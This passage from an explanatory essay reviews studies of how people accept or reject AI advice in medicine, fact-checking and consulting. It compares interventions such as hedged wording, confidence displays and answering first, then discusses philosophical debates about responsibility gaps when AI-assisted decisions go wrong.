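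There is also a strong case against distrusting every AI answer. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists who discounted every mark the AI made would avoid its occasional errors but lose much of that benefit.

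Comparing AI with human advice changes the baseline for judging the harm from AI, though it doesn't reduce the harm itself. If the analyst would otherwise have asked a colleague who was wrong 30% of the time, a model that is wrong 10% of the time is an improvement, even if he believes both too readily. But a model can give the same wrong answer to every analyst in the firm, while a bad colleague misleads only the few people who ask him.

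### Right advice that people reject

Bentegeac and colleagues' trial shows how much accuracy people can lose by relying too little on AI. Doctors, most of them kidney specialists, listed up to three diagnoses for each difficult kidney case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their list. Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

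In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left the other 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that began right became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to be all the answers that began right, including ones where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this result doesn't show that doctors resisted 68 wrong suggestions.

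Before seeing the AI's suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Chance differences between the groups may explain this, but some doctors may also have tried less hard because they knew they would get help. The rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group therefore probably overstates how much the advice helped, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate.

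Other trials show the same gap between doctors with AI and AI alone. Sánchez reports one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors solved complex cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another by Everett and colleagues, who tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
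| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scoring differed between trials, so figures are comparable only within a row. Goh and colleagues' trial was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 8 points, but even that gain would have left the doctors well below GPT-4 alone. All three trials used written cases that lay out the relevant facts, which real patients don't do, so AI alone might do considerably worse in a clinic.

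People working with AI sometimes do better than either people or AI alone. According to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than either the model or students without it. This requires people to accept the model's answers where it is more accurate than they are and to reject enough of its errors.

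Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, interviewed Alex Moehring, who had studied why fact-checkers and radiologists reject good advice from AI. The AI in both experiments was a classifier, which gives a probability instead of a written answer. Fact-checkers sometimes overrode it even when it gave a 95% probability that a statement was true. On statements where its confidence was very high, they did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overestimated their own information.

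The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's assessments some weight, but too little. They also treated each assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a faint patch and raises the chance to 60%, and the AI, reacting to the same patch, also says 60%. If the two estimates were independent, the combined chance would be 69%, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 would be multiplied by 1.5 again. But the AI has added no new information, so the chance should stay at 60%. Counting the same evidence twice in this way may explain why the AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

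People can do better with AI than alone and still do worse than the AI would by itself. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to beat both when the person was better than the AI. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the averages may not hold for today's language models.

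### Which tasks carry the most risk

An AI that does worse than a person on a task can still help that person if they reject enough of its errors. The break-even calculation and Vaccaro and colleagues' results therefore both count against a simple rule that people should avoid AI on tasks they do better than it does. The rule also leaves out which questions the AI gets wrong.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid interviewed simulated patients in 260 consultations. In some of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

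When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. In the other consultations, the researchers generated suggestions but hid them from the doctors, who still made the same mistake 40% of the time when the hidden suggestion was wrong. On these figures, showing the suggestion added about 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors and the AI often made mistakes on the same cases, which limits how much harm the AI could do.

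The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of the cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. This fits the idea that people have most to lose where they already do well, but it is weak evidence. A case counted as easy if the doctors who saw it without AI got it right, and only about three doctors saw each case that way. Some cases will have looked easy because those doctors happened to get them right, which makes the AI seem harmful on them, and chance errors will have exaggerated its benefit on the hardest cases.

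The strategy case is better evidence, because the researchers assigned AI at random and the 84.5% came from 129 people. GPT-4 failed on a question that most consultants could answer. The risk is greatest on tasks like this, which people usually get right and the AI usually gets wrong. Such tasks are hard to spot in advance, especially when the AI has just done well on something that looks similar.

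Harm also depends on how easily a person can check the answer. A radiologist can look again at a spot that an AI has marked, but a doctor checking a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI has helped more reliably in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, but no trial in the review tested the idea. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more often when its output was harder to verify. Difficulty in checking can also lead to underreliance, since a doctor who can't confirm a correct suggestion may keep a wrong diagnosis. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors benefited from AI even on cases that were hard to check, because GPT-5 was much more accurate than they were.

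Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite the meta-analysis's finding that AI helps more with creating content than with making decisions. One likely reason is that a person can discard the bad ideas from a list of ten shoe ideas and keep the good ones, while choosing the wrong brand makes the whole recommendation wrong.

The whole report depended on one figure, the dishwasher estimate. The analyst might not have found the right figure alone either. Someone who sold kitchen equipment might have, so following the model would have done more harm to their estimate.

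## Which measures reduce the acceptance of wrong answers

A warning that made the analyst doubt the €400 million figure could have saved the client €6 million, but it might also have made him reject correct answers. To judge a measure, we need to know both effects. Rewards with immediate feedback reduced both kinds of mistake in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but few offices can provide such feedback.

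### Saying "I'm not sure"

Changing a model's wording takes almost no effort. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with a model's help. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the model less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

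These figures from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) show that the exact phrase greatly affects how often people rely on an answer.

| Wording before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is not.

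The effect of hedging depends on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and it hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones. If a hedge cuts acceptance from 80% to 40%, people accept 4.8 fewer wrong answers and 6.4 fewer right ones. Hedging is then worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (6.4/4.8). If the model had placed the same 28 hedges at random, it would have hedged on average four right answers for every wrong one, and accepting a wrong answer would have to do at least four times as much harm.

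In Kumaran's tests, models' stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so hedges based on it may be closer to random. This could explain a result that *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites, in which people accepted fewer answers when the AI hedged but were no more accurate. The same paper describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about, so knowing it was unsure didn't help them decide. Microsoft, where most of the research for Kim and colleagues' experiment took place, suggests hedged wording to product designers but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

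### Bars, percentages and coloured words

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to all of it, even if only one step is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts are doubtful. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw confidence shown as a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, or red shading on each word according to the model's uncertainty about it.

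| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Figure for each step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays measurably improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the model more often overall, and its effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. Perhaps answers with little red shading looked reassuring. Shading also can't mark what the model left out, such as the lifetime of a dishwasher.

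The confidence figures for each step had a different drawback. People who saw them clicked on the model's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no confidence information, and they also searched the web less. They agreed with the model about as often as people who didn't see the diagram, but they seem to have used it instead of checking elsewhere.

Villavicencio and colleagues left the model's confidence figures unchanged, including overconfident ones, because users would see those figures. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the displays with that model, but more accurate confidence figures might have led to better decisions.

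People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

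In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers showed answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with various labels, percentages and notes on sources. These additions had small effects on how people rated the answers, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether people would have acted differently.

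A more promising approach is to show people how well the AI has done on similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Showing the AI's record on similar earlier cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

If the analyst had known that the model was right 90% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on market sizes, he would have known which answers to check. A hospital can often build a record of an AI's accuracy by comparing its diagnoses with later biopsies, but a consulting firm may never learn how large a market was.

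### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues combined an overall accuracy figure with a signal for each case. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

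One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal beside each recommendation. To set the colour, the researchers prompted three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaged the ratings. According to the trial's registration, the signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

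Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the signals helped in the trial. But the score covers all six cases, so it combines the signals' effects when the advice was wrong and when it was right. Very different combinations of these effects could produce the same 7.6 points, and they would lead to different results where wrong advice is rarer than in the trial.

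| Assumed change with right advice | Implied change with wrong advice | Average when half the advice is wrong | Average when 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +7.6 points | +3.5 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +0.8 points |
| −1 point | +16.2 points | +7.6 points | −0.1 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points | −3.7 points |

If doctors did even one point worse on cases with correct advice because of the signals, the signals would do slightly more harm than good at an error rate of 1 in 20, assuming that all points matter equally. Such a loss is plausible. A green signal required complete confidence from all three models, so much of the correct advice may have carried an orange or red signal. But a green signal could also make doctors more willing to accept correct advice.

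The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy reminder from that of the coloured signal, because the same doctors saw both. Wang's results suggest that the coloured signal had the larger effect.

The inserted errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than errors a model makes itself. GPT-5.1 was rating altered versions of its own recommendations. If it had made the mistakes itself, it might have been confident in them, and the other two models might have been too if they had learned the same misconceptions.

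### Explanations

In the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, *c* is the effort the check takes and *d* is the chance that it finds the error. An explanation helps people catch errors if it lowers *c* or raises *d*. Otherwise, it may just make the answer more convincing, as it seems to have done in the used-car experiment.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats in a study of 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

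| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists followed it when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Only the last of the three gains in accuracy was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning seems to have improved accuracy mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. GPT-4 also gave correct advice more often in that format.

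An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right still favoured the step-by-step format. However, the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this restriction leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

The result for the list of five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. The researchers suggest that a list can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 made errors on different cases depending on the format. Its leading diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the steps. Radiologists may have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses unaided, so the list may be less harmful than it appears from the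 figures.

### Sources

A source lets the reader compare the answer with something outside the model, while an explanation comes from the same model as the error and may repeat it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely on the model more, while sources helped them reject more of its wrong answers. Warren and colleagues report that people who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The sources also made people more confident in their own answers. Other research suggests that many people don't click on links but engage more with evidence shown on the same page.

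Reading the source isn't always enough to keep people from accepting a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right at first.

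| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: doctor switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support the AI, doctors corrected 93 of their own errors and gave up 15 right answers. These changes did more good than harm unless giving up a right answer was more than about six times as harmful as correcting an error was beneficial. Taking the sources into account was also reasonable, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors thought a source supported it and on 65.8% of the others.

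The doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the answers, so the figures don't show that the sources caused them to switch. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source. Still, the 15 lost answers show that people can check a source and remain wrong.

### Answering first and other forced pauses

A forced pause makes people think before they can accept an answer. For example, a doctor might first have to complete a checklist or name an alternative diagnosis. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, and Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they found that such pauses reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people tended to dislike the most effective designs. If a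 firm adopts these designs, its staff may therefore look for ways around them.

One way to reduce the acceptance of wrong answers is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and lay people deferred to the AI more if they saw its recommendation first.

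But deferring less can make people less accurate. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly improved doctors' accuracy if the doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Suppose the analyst and the model would disagree on 30 questions. The model is right on 18, the analyst on 6, and neither on the other 6. The analyst follows the model 90% of the time if he sees its answer first, and 50% of the time if he writes his own first.

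| | Sees the model's answer first | Writes his own first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10.8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Right answers rejected | 1.8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Questions right | 16.8 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

A user who writes his own answer first accepts 4.8 fewer wrong answers but rejects 7.2 more right ones, so doing this is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The threshold would be lower if the model were right on fewer of the disputed questions.

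Evidence from doctors is mixed on whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors' scores in the two orders were only three points apart, so the order seems to have made little difference. In Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial, doctors answered first and often kept a wrong diagnosis after GPT-5 had suggested the right one. The trial didn't test the opposite order, so it doesn't show whether answering first made them more stubborn.

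An extra step before the answer can also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, each with stated requirements. Half of them first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences. These people spent less time reviewing the AI's recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the task that the AI had asked about.

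For example, the AI might ask whether someone wants to install the lock themselves, respect that preference, and then recommend an installation date that falls after the deadline. The person feels understood and doesn't notice the date. Questions about preferences help an AI tailor its answer, but they don't make the person work out their own answer to compare with it.

Answering first also leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI advised them, which the analyst's firm lacked. This record is useful whether or not answering first improves accuracy.

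### Training

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial did considerably worse with flawed advice, despite having taken a 20-hour AI course. The doctors in the traffic-light trial also had AI training, so the 7.6-point gain there was in addition to any effect of the training. Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither shows how much the training helped.

Some training may teach people what they already know. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, many people said they checked the answers because AI makes mistakes, including people who saw no confidence information. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half right. Of the 180 people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 said they always or often check details for themselves when they use AI.

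Knowing that AI makes mistakes gives people a reason to check its answers, but to find a mistake they also have to know what to look for. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each reviewed one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six found the broken requirement, and only one found the contradiction. A course on how language models work would probably not have helped those who missed the errors much, because they needed to compare the recommendations with the requirements and the source.

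Training in the subject itself looks more useful. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones, though the groups may also have differed in other ways. Wang's findings also support practice, since people who saw the AI's record on similar cases made better decisions, though they did not report understanding the system any better. A firm could give its analysts 20 of a model's old market estimates, tell them which were wrong, and have them work out why.

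*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic task. It also notes that little research has examined the risks of AI use at this stage of medical training.

### Checking against records

A program can find some errors without human judgement, such as a model's citation of a court case that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes such a tool from Free Law Project, the US non-profit that published the guide. The tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags the ones it can't find.

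Free Law Project's lookup tool can confirm that a case exists, but a lawyer still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Checking whether a later court has overturned it takes a different tool, called a citator, which tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice that the model has conceded a point the client needed. Free Law Project is also building a free citator, so it has an interest in promoting both tools, but it is open about these limits.

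Suppose a draft brief cites two cases that the model invented and three real cases that it misdescribed. Suppose also that a lawyer who reads the cases finds 80% of each type of error.

| Check | Invented cases left | Misdescribed cases left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Database only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The database improves on no check, and slightly on reading alone. But if the lawyer sees that every remaining citation is real and decides not to read the cases, three errors remain instead of one. Professional rules may require the lawyer to verify the citations, but the tool will still make it tempting to skip the reading.

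This kind of check rejects few right answers. It will wrongly flag a real case that is missing from the database, but the lawyer can usually find the case elsewhere. The main limitation is that many answers can't be compared with any record. Even if public records confirmed both inputs of the dishwasher estimate, they wouldn't reveal the missing step.

### The measures compared

A firm could reasonably start by checking citations automatically, which is cheap and rarely leads anyone to reject a right answer. For estimates where an error could cost a client millions, it could also have analysts write down their own figure before seeing the AI's, even though they sometimes stick with it when it is wrong. None of these measures has strong evidence from ordinary work, where errors are rarer than in the experiments.

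| Measure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | Reduces it | Probably increases it, unless hedges fall mostly on wrong answers | Moderate: an experiment with 404 people, but other research found no gain in accuracy |
| Confidence bar or figure for each step | No measurable change | No measurable change | Moderate: one experiment with 192 people and one model |
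| Shading on uncertain words | May increase it | May reduce it | Weak: agreement rose overall in the same experiment |
| AI's record on similar cases | Probably reduces it | Unclear | Weak to moderate: one study of 272 people |
| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Probably reduces it | Unknown | Moderate for the overall gain: one trial of 72 doctors, with half the advice wrong |
| Step-by-step explanation | Little change compared with a diagnosis alone | May reduce it | Weak to moderate: 101 radiologists, but only four cases with wrong advice |
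| List of five diagnoses | May increase it | Little change or a small increase | Weak: the same experiment, with errors on different cases |
| Sources | Reduce it if they expose the error, may increase it if they seem to support a wrong answer | Probably reduce it if they support a right answer | Moderate for the benefit of sources, weak for the harm |
| Answering first and other forced pauses | Reduce it | May increase it | Moderate for overreliance, mixed for accuracy |
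| Training in how AI works | Unknown, and many errors remain | Unknown | Weak: the trials had no untrained group |
| Checking citations against records | Catches most invented cases but no misdescribed ones | Almost none | Strong for what the tool can detect, but no test of whether lawyers then read less |

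## Who is morally responsible for a joint error

A firm that adopted all these measures would still sometimes send a client a wrong figure. If the client asked who was responsible, people at the firm could give different answers without contradicting each other, because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Causing a harm, deserving blame for it, owing an explanation and owing repair are different things, and they can apply to different parties. Suppose a waiter trips on a loose floorboard and spills soup on a customer's coat. He caused the damage but doesn't deserve blame for it. He still owes the customer an explanation, and the restaurant owes her a clean coat even though it didn't spill the soup.

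In the dishwasher case, the analyst, the manager, the model and its developer all contributed to the loss. So did the client, who makes dishwashers, knows how long they last, and still built the warehouse. Identifying these causes is easy, but it does little to settle who is morally responsible.

Blame requires more than causing an error. Philosophers usually set two further conditions, which *Owning Decisions* (2024) describes as knowing what one is doing and having control over it. Neither is as strict as it sounds. The analyst didn't know that €400 million was wrong, but he should have known that it might be, and we often blame people for what they carelessly fail to find out. He couldn't control what the model wrote, but he could control whether he copied it.

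Some philosophers think that carelessness alone doesn't deserve blame, because a careless person may not have had bad intentions or even thought about the risk. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, points out that if they are right, carelessness is blameless with or without AI. He also distinguishes blame from the moral duty to compensate a victim, and suggests it may sometimes be fair to demand compensation from people who don't deserve blame.

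### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias began with ordinary products, whose instructions tell the user what to expect and so give him control. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to do that. Matthias thought that machines that learn would break this arrangement, for the following reasons:

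1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee or control.
2. Programmers do not write a learning machine's behaviour line by line, and they cannot inspect what it has learned for errors.
3. The machine's behaviour depends increasingly on the people and situations it meets in use.
4. To stay useful, it has to keep learning in use, which means making mistakes.
5. People often cannot supervise it, because it has more information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
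6. Society cannot do without such machines.

He concluded that learning machines will do harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, even if it could prove that waiting times would fall in the long run.

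Some of these premises fit professional work with a language model much better than others. Nobody at the developer wrote the €400 million figure, and nobody could have found it by reading the model's code. But although the developer has little control over a particular answer, it can do a good deal to limit the number of wrong ones. It can measure how often the model is wrong, train it to abstain more often, and decide whether it is good enough to release.

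The model's answer also depends on what the user asks. The analyst asked for the size of the market instead of the figures he needed to calculate it. He therefore has some of the control that the developer lacks.

The premise about learning in use mostly doesn't apply to language models. A model can draw on earlier conversations, but the trained model itself usually stays the same until the developer releases a new version, so the developer can test the same model that the analyst will use. The model will still make mistakes, but not because it has to experiment during use, as Matthias's lifts do.

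Supervision matters most. Nobody could check every decision of a system that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, whereas the analyst had a phone and 15 minutes to check the estimate. Matthias anticipated the proposal that an expert should verify a machine's results. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, he replied that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. His reply is good for a remote clinic but poor for a consulting firm, where checking an estimate takes far less time than writing the report. It is stronger when checking takes as much expertise as doing the work.

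A consulting firm can also estimate the size of a market without a language model, as consultants did long before these models existed. A firm that chooses a faster method when a slower, safer one is available has less excuse if the faster one fails.

The first premise depends on what counts as foreseeing a harm. The analyst could not foresee that the model would fail to account for how long a dishwasher lasts, but he could foresee that some of its estimates would be wrong. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic such as "97% of lifts work well" doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But we can blame people for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, and on most nights he won't hit anyone. If the analyst knew that 5% of the model's market estimates were wrong, he had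 enough reason to phone a supplier and check this one before a client spent millions.

Matthias's argument is therefore weak where the user has the time and knowledge to check, and stronger where he lacks either.

### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist, but not where someone was careless or meant harm. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted, and she is still to blame. People who believe in gaps therefore have to describe a case in which everyone took proper care and, because the machine acted autonomously, nobody deserves blame. Königs says they have not made clear when this happens.

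Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would do much damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warned that designers and users who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people don't escape blame, so they still have a reason to take care.

This reply works only if people know what counts as careless. Engineers have had generations to settle that for bridges, but it isn't yet settled whether a consultant who verifies two of the five inputs to a model's estimate has been careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point against Simpson and Müller, who compared blameless AI accidents to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Whether we can set standards of care for AI as we do for bridges is the question in dispute.

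Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, because anyone who understands the two words must see a problem. Königs had already accepted in a footnote that one could define the term so that every gap is a problem, in which case he would claim that there are no gaps. They disagree mostly about how to define "responsibility gap", and settling that would not help a client who has lost €6 million.

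In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), he holds that there is no gap once we are clear about the concepts. The different meanings of responsibility partly support this. "Nobody is responsible for the lost €6 million" may be true if it means that nobody deserves blame, but it is almost certainly false if it means that nobody owes the client an explanation.

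Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also separate the meanings, but they find four gaps instead of none. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took care, and the figure was still wrong |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | The manager asks why the report favours one city, and the analyst can only repeat what the model wrote |
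| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens of what a public body decided | A ministry cuts a subsidy because of an estimate from a contractor's AI, and the contractor won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The firm gives its staff a language model but no training and no time to check its answers |

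A remedy for one gap may not help with another. A model that explained its reasoning perfectly might help the analyst answer his manager, but it would not give him more time before the deadline.

### Many hands

Large organisations had trouble working out who was to blame long before they used AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this "problem of many hands" to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. So many people contribute to a computer system that when it causes harm, each can truthfully say their part was small. In the dishwasher case, the contributors include the person who bought the software, the analyst, the manager, the developer's engineers, the raters who may have preferred confident answers, and the executives who approved the release. Perhaps all of them were slightly careless, or perhaps none were.

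Königs leaves this problem aside. His engineer builds and operates her vehicle alone, which keeps the example simple but makes it unlike most professional work.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener considers the same group of people and finds too many of them responsible, rather than too few. He is concerned with answerability, which means owing an explanation. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

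Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's parents an explanation, even if he can only say that he did his best and couldn't stop in time. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. For example, a parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

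David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. But even if the driver owes the parents nothing as a matter of responsibility, refusing to speak to them would be cruel, and Kiener's view explains why.

Kiener also denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. The analyst's copying and the manager's signature were both necessary for the wrong figure to reach the client, so the analyst and the manager each owe an explanation for the whole loss, not just half of it. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to explain, and the client may reasonably ask the others first.

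The client cannot demand an explanation from several hundred people, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he asked whether people can take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by declaring it. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He now answers that volunteers were already answerable, and that by volunteering they give others permission to single them out. A manager's signature on a report could be a promise to volunteer if something goes wrong.

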